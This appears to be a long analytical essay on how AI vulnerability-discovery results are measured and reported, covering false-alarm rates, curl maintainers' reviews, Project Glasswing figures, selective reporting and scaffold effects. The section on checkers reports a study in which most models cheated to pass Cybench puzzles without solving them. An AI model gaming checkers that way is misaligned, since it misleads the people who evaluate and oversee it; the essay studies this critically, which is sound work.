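Heelan knew that his code contained a flaw, but in an ordinary search most files contain none, and each sound file can produce a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 files, ten of which contain a vulnerability, and flags 80% of the flawed files and 5% of the sound ones. It flags eight flawed files and about 50 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. False alarms dominate even at a 5% error rate because there are 99 sound files for every flawed one.

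Suppose an AI reviewer goes through the files ten times and the testers keep every file it flags at least once. If its errors are independent from run to run, it will almost certainly find all ten flaws, but it will also flag 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of the sound files. Those almost 400 false alarms reduce precision from 14% to 2.5%. At two hours per file, checking the flagged files would take more than 800 hours instead of about 115. A report that gave only pass@10 would show an improvement from 80% to nearly 100%.

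The testers could instead keep only files that at least three of the ten runs flagged. If the runs' errors were independent, this would leave about 11 false alarms alongside the ten flaws. But the model may misread a confusing piece of code the same way every time. If every run flags the same 50 files that have no flaw, this rule removes none of them.

Voting can also discard the bugs that are hardest to find. In Heelan's first test, two thirds of the runs reported no bug and only 8% found the real one, so a majority vote would have rejected the correct answer. Vulnerabilities that experts have missed for years are likely to be ones a model finds only occasionally, so voting is a poor substitute for a real check in those cases.

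Narrowing the search helps more. If a preliminary ranking picks out 100 files that contain eight of the ten flaws, the same reviewer flags six or seven of those flaws and four or five files without flaws, so more than half its flags are right. Anthropic rates files before it starts its agents, which can therefore improve precision as well as save money. To make nine flags in ten correct across all 1,000 files, the reviewer would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A check that accepts only inputs that corrupt memory can come close to that rate, because the error must happen before the agent can report it.

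### What curl's maintainers confirmed

The people who maintain software are often the last to check a reported vulnerability, and the work can overwhelm them. Curl is a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He said the reports were better than ever, but he was spending almost all his days on them.

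An earlier post of his, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes one example of this process. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project the results on 6 May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

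The scan's method helps explain the errors. According to its notes, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked every candidate by rereading the source code. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so a crash detector would have had nothing to confirm. Whether the other findings were vulnerabilities depended on what curl promises its users, which the maintainers know best.

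Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more or subtler problems than earlier tools. He also noted that curl was only one project, and an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and tools find the easy bugs first. The scan described about twenty other bugs with barely any false positives, so the model was fairly reliable at spotting defects but poor at judging which were vulnerabilities.

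The same pattern appeared in November 2026, when OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the reports were high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

| Reports | Total | Pointed to a real bug | Counted as a vulnerability |
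|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 112 | 112 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 41 | 5 |

A company could honestly describe the November reports as 91% accurate or 11% accurate, depending on whether it meant bugs or vulnerabilities.

These figures measure precision, and curl's later history gives a rough idea of recall. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 more, including one significant enough to bring the release forward. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, up from about 30 in late spring. Developers may have introduced some of the additional 50 or so after the May scan, but the scan probably missed many that were already there. Its single confirmed finding therefore did not mean that curl had almost no flaws left.

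### From findings to published flaws

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, produced far larger numbers. By May 2026, the model had flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real. Anthropic says 62.4% of the 1,752 deserved a high or critical rating.

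Among the findings that proved real, the reviewers agreed about 69% of the time that the severity was high or critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of a smaller set of 198 reports. The two measures differ, but the larger review suggests that the model often overrates the severity of what it finds.

Anthropic also projected that 62.4% of the 6,202 findings rated high or critical, or nearly 3,900, would be confirmed as flaws of that severity. The projection holds only if the assessed findings resemble the rest of the 6,202. It doesn't apply to the other 16,800 or so findings, which the model rated as less serious and the review did not include.

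In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Only 126 of the 23,019 Glasswing findings had become CVE entries, and attackers had used one of those. He concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped relative to the evidence, and that its impact so far was real but modest.

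That conclusion is about impact, and we can infer little from it about the models' skill at finding flaws. Attackers exploit few genuine vulnerabilities, whoever finds them. The exploitation rate for all vulnerabilities in the same period was 1.4%, so the 1.3% rate for AI-assisted finds gives no reason to think they are less real.

But the comparison is rough. Garrity got the 1.4% by dividing the 495 vulnerabilities newly found to be exploited, many of them published in earlier years, by all the CVEs published in the half-year. The 1.3% is instead the exploited share of a particular group of flaws. It also rests on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate for AI-assisted finds could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

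Evidence of attacks also takes time to appear. Among the vulnerabilities that joined VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median gap between publication and evidence of exploitation was 80 days. Many AI-assisted finds had been public for less time than that. The low exploitation rate could even mean that defenders fixed flaws before attackers learned of them, which would be a success for the search that found them.

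Few Glasswing findings have been published, for similar reasons. A finding becomes a CVE entry only after someone validates it, the maintainers receive it and agree that it is a vulnerability, and, usually, they prepare a fix. Anthropic has described independent human review as the slowest step, and curl's experience suggests that maintainers are also a bottleneck. By 21 July, VulnCheck counted 27 released patches among 1,611 tracked findings. About two months later, it counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects, although some of the increase may reflect late updates to Anthropic's public ledger.

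Slow disclosure makes the claims harder to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. VulnCheck later counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, and so questioned Anthropic's updated claim that 91.4% of findings were real. But a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else had already reported, so the combined total can't show how many findings were false. The reviews support about 1,600 real findings among those rated high or critical, and the headline figure of 23,019 is still the model's own estimate.

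### When the checker accepts a cheat

An automatic checker can be wrong too, and retries make a false pass more likely. Agents sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task it is supposed to verify, which evaluators call cheating. If an agent that can't solve a task cheats undetected in 1% of runs, the chance that it appears to solve the task at least once in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

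Cheating distorts results most on tasks the agent rarely solves. If the agent solves a task in 20% of runs and gets a cheat past the checker in another 1%, about one accepted run in 21 is a cheat. If it solves the task in only 0.1% of runs and cheats at the same rate, ten in eleven are. Testers need the most attempts on these hard tasks, so a checker that seems good enough for one run per task may be useless at a hundred. A crash detector that wrongly accepted 1% of ordinary failures would have the same problem.

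In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cheat. They ran 22 models once on each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles under each of three sets of instructions. A language model audited every run for cheating, a program searched for signs it had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as a solve only if it shows no sign of cheating.

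| Instructions to the model | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes | Solves | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 132 | 26.1% |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately | 18.6% | 204 | 174 | 36.0% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 | 174 | 34.4% |

(The middle row covers 21 models, because one model's runs ended without valid attempts.)

When the models had no instructions, 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The pass rate was 41.5%, and the solve rate was 26.1%. Earlier audits found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of the Cybench runs they examined. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating, which includes failed attempts to cheat, and partly to testing models without any warning.

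Inflation, the gap between a model's pass rate and its solve rate, reaches a factor of five for GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles but solved only two. But a model that cheats on a puzzle may also be able to solve it legitimately. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, GPT-5.4 solved nine and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight solves to 20, all without cheating. Across all the models, the solve rate with these instructions was around 35%, so the original 41.5% pass rate probably overstated their ability by about six points rather than fifteen. Each model had only one run per puzzle and condition, so the figures for individual models are less certain than the totals.

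Even under the strictest instructions, eight models passed puzzles by cheating, in 11 runs, or 2.2% of all runs. If every run had a 2.2% chance of a cheated pass, the chance of at least one would be about 20% over ten runs and 89% over a hundred. These are upper limits because the rates vary between models and puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such instructions as an easy first step, but say that evaluators must also secure the test environment.

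Vals AI, which publishes model rankings, did this with its CyberBench test. It reran the tasks on isolated machines with a stricter grader and replaced its earlier scores. Auditing transcripts also matters, but it is harder for long runs. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the language model auditor often missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added the other checks. A tester who stops at the first accepted run has to audit only that run's transcript for each task, and can resume the search if that run turns out to have involved cheating.

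## Reporting the best run and leaving out the rest

Selection after the fact means choosing which results to report after seeing them. It can make a system look better than it is, even when every reported success is genuine. A team might present the cheapest successful run, the oldest bug, the program where the search went best, or the metric on which its system beat rivals.

Suppose an agent searches ten equally flawed programs and finds an average of two flaws in each. The counts will vary by luck, and the highest will typically be four or five. A team that presents only the program with the highest count as its case study at least doubles the agent's apparent yield without reporting anything false.

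Some selection is unavoidable, because nobody can describe a thousand findings in one article, and describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. This selection does little harm if the team also reports the total number of runs, their total cost, and the rule it used to pick its examples. It is even better if the team fixes the rule before the search, because it then has to report whatever the rule picks.

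### A $50 run in a $20,000 search

The April 2026 account of Mythos Preview by Carlini and colleagues is a useful case because they publish many of the totals that such announcements usually omit. The OpenBSD search, with a different file for each agent, took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. It produced the 27-year-old crash bug and several dozen other findings, which gives four different prices:

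| What the money bought | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An average run | $20,000 ÷ 1,000 | Under $20 |
| An average finding | $20,000 ÷ 36 to 60 | About $330 to $560 at most |
| The showcase bug, counting the whole search | $20,000 ÷ 1 | Under $20,000 |
| The showcase bug, counting only its own run | Reported directly | Under $50 |

(The second row assumes that "several dozen" means three to five dozen.)

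The $50 figure leaves out the other 999 or so runs. Quoted without Carlini and colleagues' warning about hindsight, it makes it seem that someone could have bought the result for $50, which nobody could have done. At the average price, $50 pays for two or three runs. If about one run in twenty produced a finding, those runs would have a 10% to 14% chance of producing any finding, and a far smaller chance of finding this bug.

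The published totals also don't imply that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting the bug, because most of the runs looked at other files. If only one run examined the flawed file, the model succeeded on its only try, which is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The totals show what the search cost, but not how well the model detects the bug when it reads the flawed code. Other researchers have tried to measure that by giving models the relevant code, but this requires someone to know where the bug is.

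Carlini and colleagues chose this bug because it was the most critical one they found in OpenBSD. Any search that finds bugs has a most critical one, so this example doesn't establish how often a search finds bugs this serious. Even if 1,000 runs on a similar system found one that serious on average, another 1,000 runs would find none about 37% of the time.

The bug's age is also a weak measure of skill. A flaw can survive for 27 years because it is hard to see or because nobody looked there. Carlini and colleagues make the second point about another showcase, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, arguing that the models' scale lets them search files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. The OpenBSD bug's structure is better evidence of skill, because triggering it requires two separate mistakes in the code to combine with an arithmetic overflow.

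### What the other totals support

For some searches Carlini and colleagues give enough information to work out a success rate, and for others they don't.

| Search | Attempts | Reported result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws in OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs | Several dozen findings | A few per 100 runs |
| New flaws in FFmpeg | Several hundred runs | Several important flaws, no total | Unknown |
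| Remote attacks on the Linux kernel | Several thousand scans | No working exploit | Zero |
| Local attacks on the Linux kernel | Not stated | Nearly a dozen working exploit chains | Unknown |
| Known Linux flaws | 40, picked from 100 | More than half exploited | Over 50% of 40 |
| Programs in the OSS-Fuzz collection | One run on each of about 7,000 entry points | Ten complete takeovers | About 1 in 700 |

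The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000. If "several hundred" runs means 300 to 500, each cost $20 to $33, slightly more than a run in the OpenBSD search. Carlini and colleagues chose to describe a 16-year-old flaw that they say was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They chose the OpenBSD bug for its severity, but the FFmpeg bug is interesting because years of fuzzing and human review had missed it.

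The Linux result is valuable because it is a failure. The model found many flaws that let an attacker write outside the proper area of memory, many of which could be triggered remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. If 3,000 of the scans had been independent attempts at an exploit, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The true limit is higher, because many scans probably never got as far as attempting one.

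By contrast, the account gives no number of attempts for the nearly dozen local exploits, which let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. They show that the model can write such exploits, but not how often it succeeds. The same is true of an anecdote in which Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and woke up to a complete exploit, since the account doesn't include the number of nights that produced nothing.

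Carlini and colleagues tested the model on known flaws by giving it a list of 100 Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that it considered potentially exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each, and succeeded more than half the time. Because it picked them before trying any, the result is a fair estimate of how often it succeeds on flaws it expects to be able to exploit. The successes make up at least 21% of the original list.

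The team then wrote up the two exploits that it thought best demonstrated the model's capabilities. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, but these figures again leave out the failed attempts. If all 40 attempts had cost $1,500 each and 21 had worked, the average cost per success would have been about $2,900. The flaws were public, and in a few cases the model referred to published exploitation guides, so this test is weaker evidence of original work than the searches for new flaws.

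The OSS-Fuzz test is the best of these for comparing models because each model gets only one run per target, so there is no best run to choose and every failure counts. OSS-Fuzz is a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand of the projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. The targets are roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Each run's grade depends on the worst crash it causes, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

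Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, compared with about 250 to 275 each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reached tier 5 on ten separate targets, while the older models never got past tier 3. A 1-in-700 success rate is low, but if Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to reach tier 5, the chance that all ten successes would come from Mythos Preview is about one in a thousand, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck.

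A team can also publish its best runs without misleading readers if it reports the average beside them. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities, Anthropic reported both the highest tier each model reached in three trials and its average performance across all trials. It also gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

Leaving out some tasks matters less when the tester states how many. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document released with the model that describes its tests, Anthropic reports a perfect score on 35 of Cybench's 40 puzzles. It says it left out the other five because of infrastructure constraints. Readers can therefore work out that the model would have scored 87.5% on the full set even if it had failed all five.

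### Why 181 exploits are not 181 bugs

Perhaps the most quoted comparison in the account is that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working Firefox exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote two. Carlini and colleagues don't state how many trials Mythos Preview had, but Anthropic reports 250 in the system card. The test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories with five trials each. In each trial, the model could use all the crashes and was told to start from one category. To succeed, it had to choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that copied a secret file.

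As in the earlier test of Opus 4.6, the target lacked the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a working exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

Almost every successful trial relied on the same two bugs, and the model usually ended up at one of them regardless of which category it started from. The 181 successes are therefore good evidence of how reliably the model can exploit those two bugs, but not of how many bugs it can exploit.

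If the 250 trials were independent, the 72.4% success rate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. That margin applies only to repeats of Anthropic's test on the same crashes. The rate could be much lower on a browser version with the two bugs fixed.

Anthropic checked this by removing the crashes from those two bugs and running the test again. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. *Firefox 147*, an independent transcription of the system card's charts, puts Mythos Preview's overall success rate at 85.2%, although this appears to include partial successes. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that the model had identified them as promising and spent its effort on them but could not exploit them. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on which bugs are in the set.

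The same tests support very different statements about the gap between the models:

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a full exploit | 72.4% | 0.8% | About 90 to 1 |
| Trials with full or partial success | 84.0% | 15.2% | About 5.5 to 1 |
| Distinct bugs exploited | 4 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

(The first two rows describe the original test, and the last also draws on the version without the two bugs.)

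All three ratios show that Mythos Preview is better, but a reader who knows only the first would expect a much larger difference in the range of bugs the models can exploit. The first ratio still matters for security because an attacker needs only one bug that works. A model that can pick the most exploitable crash out of a large pile and exploit it most of the time is more dangerous than one that succeeds twice in 250 trials.

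Even readers who are alert to selective reporting can mistake a number of trials for a number of discoveries. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie complain that the public has seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes", yet they describe Mythos Preview as having turned vulnerabilities it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. But Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, and the 181 successes were mostly repeated attacks on the same two bugs in a weakened test program.

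### From 198 reviews to thousands of severe bugs

Carlini and colleagues also extrapolate from the reports they had reviewed to the bugs they couldn't describe. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. In 98%, the two ratings were within one level of each other. If this held for the remaining findings, Carlini and colleagues write, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

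With a sample of 198, the 95% confidence interval around 89% runs from about 84% to 93%, which is narrow enough for this purpose. But the interval assumes that the 198 were a random sample of all the findings. Carlini and colleagues say they instead triage every bug and send the most severe ones to the human reviewers first.

The reports at the front of that queue may include the clearest cases, on which a model and an expert are likely to agree, while borderline ones wait. Suppose a model has 5,000 findings and reviewers confirm its rating on 89% of the 200 clearest. Applying that rate to the whole list gives about 4,450 correct ratings. If the model is right about only 60% of the others, the true number is about 3,060, so the estimate is about 45% too high. Reviewing more reports from the front of the queue wouldn't fix this, but reviewing 198 chosen at random from the whole list would,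 for the same amount of work.

The bias could also run the other way. When a model rates many findings, the top-rated ones include a disproportionate number that it has overrated, so reviewers might disagree with those ratings more often than with lower ones. Without a random sample, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

The reviews also can't show how often the model raises false alarms, because the 198 reports had already passed Anthropic's triage. Schneier and Lie point out that the public doesn't know the error rate of the model's unfiltered output. Carlini and colleagues don't state whether the reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own. If they did, it may have influenced their ratings.

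The larger Project Glasswing review allows a partial check, and the agreement in the first sample did not carry over. If the model's exact rating had been right 89% of the time there, at least 89% of the real findings would have stayed high or critical, but only about 69% did.

The claim that there were many severe bugs held up better. The same review confirmed about 1,090 findings as high or critical, well short of the "thousands" originally projected. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos Preview announcement. The increase can't be credited to one model, since OpenAI was running a similar effort, but it suggests the surge in severe findings is real.

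### What published hashes prove

Carlini and colleagues could not show readers the flaws that were still unpatched in April, so they published 15 hashes, each labelled with the kind of vulnerability or exploit it represents. A hash is a short string that a mathematical function, here SHA-3, computes from a document. Anyone with the document can quickly compute its hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash.

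The hashes let Anthropic prove later that it had the documents in April. Once it publishes a report, anyone can compute the report's hash and compare it with the one in the April post. If they match, Anthropic must have had that exact text when it published the hash, because changing a single character would change the hash. Anthropic also couldn't have prepared two different documents with the same hash, since finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts.

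Until Anthropic publishes a document, its hash proves almost nothing about the contents. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the documents could be empty. They promise to publish each one once disclosure ends, no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

A familiar trick is to publish the hashes of many predictions and later reveal only the ones that came true. Anthropic labelled its hashes and promised to reveal all of them, so readers would notice if one stayed secret.

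But hashes can't show how many attempts failed. A team could publish the same hash for an exploit whether its agent succeeded on every run or once in ten thousand. Carlini and colleagues also chose which 15 documents to mention, so the documents aren't a representative sample of the thousands of findings.

A team could make its selection more transparent by publishing, before the search, the hash of a plan that lists the targets, the number of runs and the rule for choosing examples. Afterwards, it would release the plan and the complete logs. Readers could then check that the team had not changed its rule after seeing the results. They still couldn't rule out a second, secret search that went badly, unless an outsider had supervised the work or checked the computing bills.

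### Choosing the metric, the unit and the moment

Competing companies have a reason to choose the measure on which they do best. AISLE, a startup in Prague that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, says it matches Mythos Preview at finding them. Part of its evidence is a University of California, Berkeley scoreboard that counts public CVE entries attributed to AI agents and ranks the systems in eight categories.

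AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, wrote in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE ranked first in three of the eight categories, Anthropic in one and Google in one. In an online comment, he wrote that AISLE outranked Anthropic in four of them. Both statements can be true, because AISLE can rank above Anthropic in a category that a third system leads. By late July 2026, AISLE was first in five categories, according to the latest available count, in Lupa.cz's Czech news report *Český Aisle našel více kritických zranitelností než Anthropic*.

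One of the five leads is in critical vulnerabilities, where AISLE had 30 and Anthropic 29, a difference too small to show which system is better. AISLE also led in the total number of vulnerabilities, the number of different types, and coverage of a standard list of the 25 most dangerous types. These three leads partly overlap, because a company that publishes more vulnerabilities will usually cover more types as well.

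Having many categories also makes it easier to be first in something. If ten equally good systems competed in eight unrelated categories, each would have a 57% chance of leading at least one.

The Berkeley ranking also depends on how quickly a company's findings become public. etn.se's *Statistik*, a Swedish news report on the Berkeley data, cites a security analyst who believes the data undercount Anthropic's contribution because publication lags behind discovery. VulnCheck's count supports this, since few of the Glasswing findings had become CVE entries by mid-2026. AISLE (2026) announced in October that it had passed 500 CVEs across more than 100 software projects. This is a substantial record of confirmed flaws, but neither AISLE's total nor the Berkeley ranking shows how many runs or how much money the findings took.

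The unit counted matters as much as the category. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with helping it fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official security advisory for that version has 41 CVE entries, and only three individually credit Anthropic's team. SecurityWeek suggested that most of the others were minor defects or flaws that attackers could not realistically reach. But Mozilla often groups several memory-safety bugs under one entry, so 41 isn't a count of individual flaws. Counts for this one release range from 3 to 271 because they measure different things.

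Companies can also choose which target and moment to compare. Fort reports that in the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one of the same five. He acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows how thoroughly it searched the code. If Anthropic made only a few runs, the 5-to-1 score mostly reflects the difference in effort.

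Several AI systems searched for flaws in curl, one after another. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's security tool listed none. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its own system, and that the next day Stenberg posted the score as 0 for Mythos and 29 for AISLE. His team had not yet finished reviewing the reports. It eventually accepted 28 of the 29 as valid, according to AISLE, and six became CVEs in the next release.

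This is good evidence that AISLE's system, together with the skilled people Stenberg credits for backing it up, could find real flaws that Mythos had missed, but it doesn't show that AISLE would find more from the same starting point. The zero came from code in which the curl team had already fixed what Mythos found earlier, while AISLE's 29 came from its first look after those fixes. Anthropic's OSS Scanner found five more vulnerabilities when it examined curl in November, after AISLE's review. A fair comparison would give both systems the same budget and the same version of the code, from before anyone had fixed what either of them found.

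## Failed configurations that go unreported

A team can report every run of its agent and still publish a score that is too high if it leaves out other configurations it tested. Building an agent involves trying many configurations, and it is natural to publish the one that scores highest. When several configurations are equally good, the highest-scoring one is the luckiest, and it would usually score lower on a fresh test.

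### The best of 20 equal configurations

Suppose a team tests 20 configurations on 40 vulnerability tasks, running each configuration once per task. If every configuration has a true success rate of 30%, each should solve about 12 tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7.2 percentage points, so scores of 23% and 37% would both be unsurprising.

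A single configuration has a 6.3% chance of solving at least 17 tasks, a score of 42.5% or more. The pass@k formula also applies to whole configurations, so the chance that at least one of the 20 scores this high is 1 − (1 − 0.063)^20, or about 73%. On average, the highest of 20 scores from the same bell curve is 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is 30 + 1.87 × 7.2, or about 43.5%, even though no configuration has a true solve rate above 30%.

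A rival that tests only one configuration, with a true rate of 38%, would report a lower score than this team about three times in four. If 20 teams each tried one configuration and only the team with the highest score published, that score would be inflated by the same amount, and no team would know how many configurations had been tried.

### Why testing on the same tasks shrinks the correction

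The figure of 7.2 points would be right if each configuration had its own random sample of 40 tasks, but teams normally test all their configurations on the same 40. An easy or hard set then raises or lowers every score together, so equally good configurations score differently only because of luck in individual runs.

In the extreme case, every configuration solves the same 12 tasks and fails the other 28, so all 20 score exactly 30% and choosing the best adds nothing. More realistically, suppose each configuration has an 80% chance of solving each of ten tasks, a 40% chance for each of another ten, and no chance for the remaining 20. The average is still 30%. A task with success rate p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved, which is 0.16 for each task in the first group, 0.24 in the second and zero in the third. The total variance is 4, so the standard deviation is 2 tasks,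 or 5 percentage points. The expected best score falls to 30 + 1.87 × 5, or about 39.3%.

The general formula subtracts the part of the variation that comes from differences between tasks:

standard error = √((m(1 − m) − V) / n)

Here m is the average success rate, V is the variance of the success rates across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. In the example, V is 0.11, so the standard error is √((0.21 − 0.11) / 40), which is again 5 points.

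| Configurations tried | Expected best score, separate task samples | Expected best score, same 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| 20 | 43.5% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 48.2% | 42.5% |

A team can use this correction without knowing each task's success rate by running one configuration twice on every task and counting the tasks where the two results differ. Two runs on a task with success rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the number of disagreements estimates the variance. In the example, the team should see about eight disagreements, which gives a variance of 4 and the same 5 points.

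The smaller correction assumes that all the configurations have the same chance of solving a given task. If they are equally good on average but suited to different tasks, their scores will differ by more than random variation between runs would produce, and some of the winner's lead will reflect a good match with these 40 tasks. Teams that change their scaffold in response to test results make such a match much more likely.

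### How large the noise is in practice

Agents give different results on repeated runs even when testers try to remove randomness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. When they reran the identical configuration, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. Only two tasks changed, both from failure to success. Those two changes imply a standard error of about 6.7 points, though an estimate from so few is very rough.

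They also tested three models with the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400 and moved the scores of the two Claude models by 0.2 each. If the scaffolds were equally good and the standard error were 0.067, the best and worst of four would differ by about 0.14 on average, so luck could explain much of these gaps. None of the three gaps was statistically significant on its own. But the same scaffold came last for all three models, which would happen by luck only about one time in 16. The scaffolds probably differ, but 15 tasks are too few to show by how much.

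Larger tests have found similar or bigger swings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which the model stayed the same and only the scaffold changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% | 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
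| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | 12% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% |

For comparison, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the same scaffold. The paper's cases are probably not typical, since it argues for a position and large differences make better examples. The cases also come from different testers, so the scaffold may not have been the only thing that varied.

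Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with three models and three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The difference is partly due to the design, because they picked models with similar coding scores and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. The scaffold effect is still far larger than the noise in this test, since they ran each of the nine combinations twice and no pair of scores differed by more than one point.

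These results are surprisingly stable. If even five of the 100 tasks had been equally likely to pass or fail on each run, all nine pairs would have agreed this closely only about 2% of the time. But on tau-bench, two of 15 tasks changed outcome between identical runs. Noise evidently varies so much between benchmarks that a team has to measure it on its own tasks.

When configurations really differ, the best score is part skill and part luck. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 configurations average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and run-to-run luck adds noise with the same standard deviation. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or 7.1 points, and the expected best score is about 43%. Half the variance comes from true differences between configurations, so on average only half of the best configuration's 13-point lead over the mean is real,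 and it would score about 36.6% in a rerun.

### Scaffold and effort in vulnerability tests

These benchmarks cover customer service and general software work. The closest evidence on vulnerability discovery comes from *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its 60 tasks, drawn from 16 real C or C++ programs, an agent reads a program's source code and constructs an input that makes the program take a particular branch, one side of a decision in the code. In one version of the test, the agent can ask how close its input came. Reaching a branch is only part of finding a vulnerability, but it is necessary when the flaw lies deep in a program.

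The same model's score in this version depended heavily on the scaffold:

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Scaffold from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code but lost to it with Terminus 2, so which model looked better depended on the scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max solved 18 of 60 tasks (30%) with Claude Code and none with another scaffold, a gap that luck can't plausibly explain. A claim that quotes the 30% should therefore name Claude Code.

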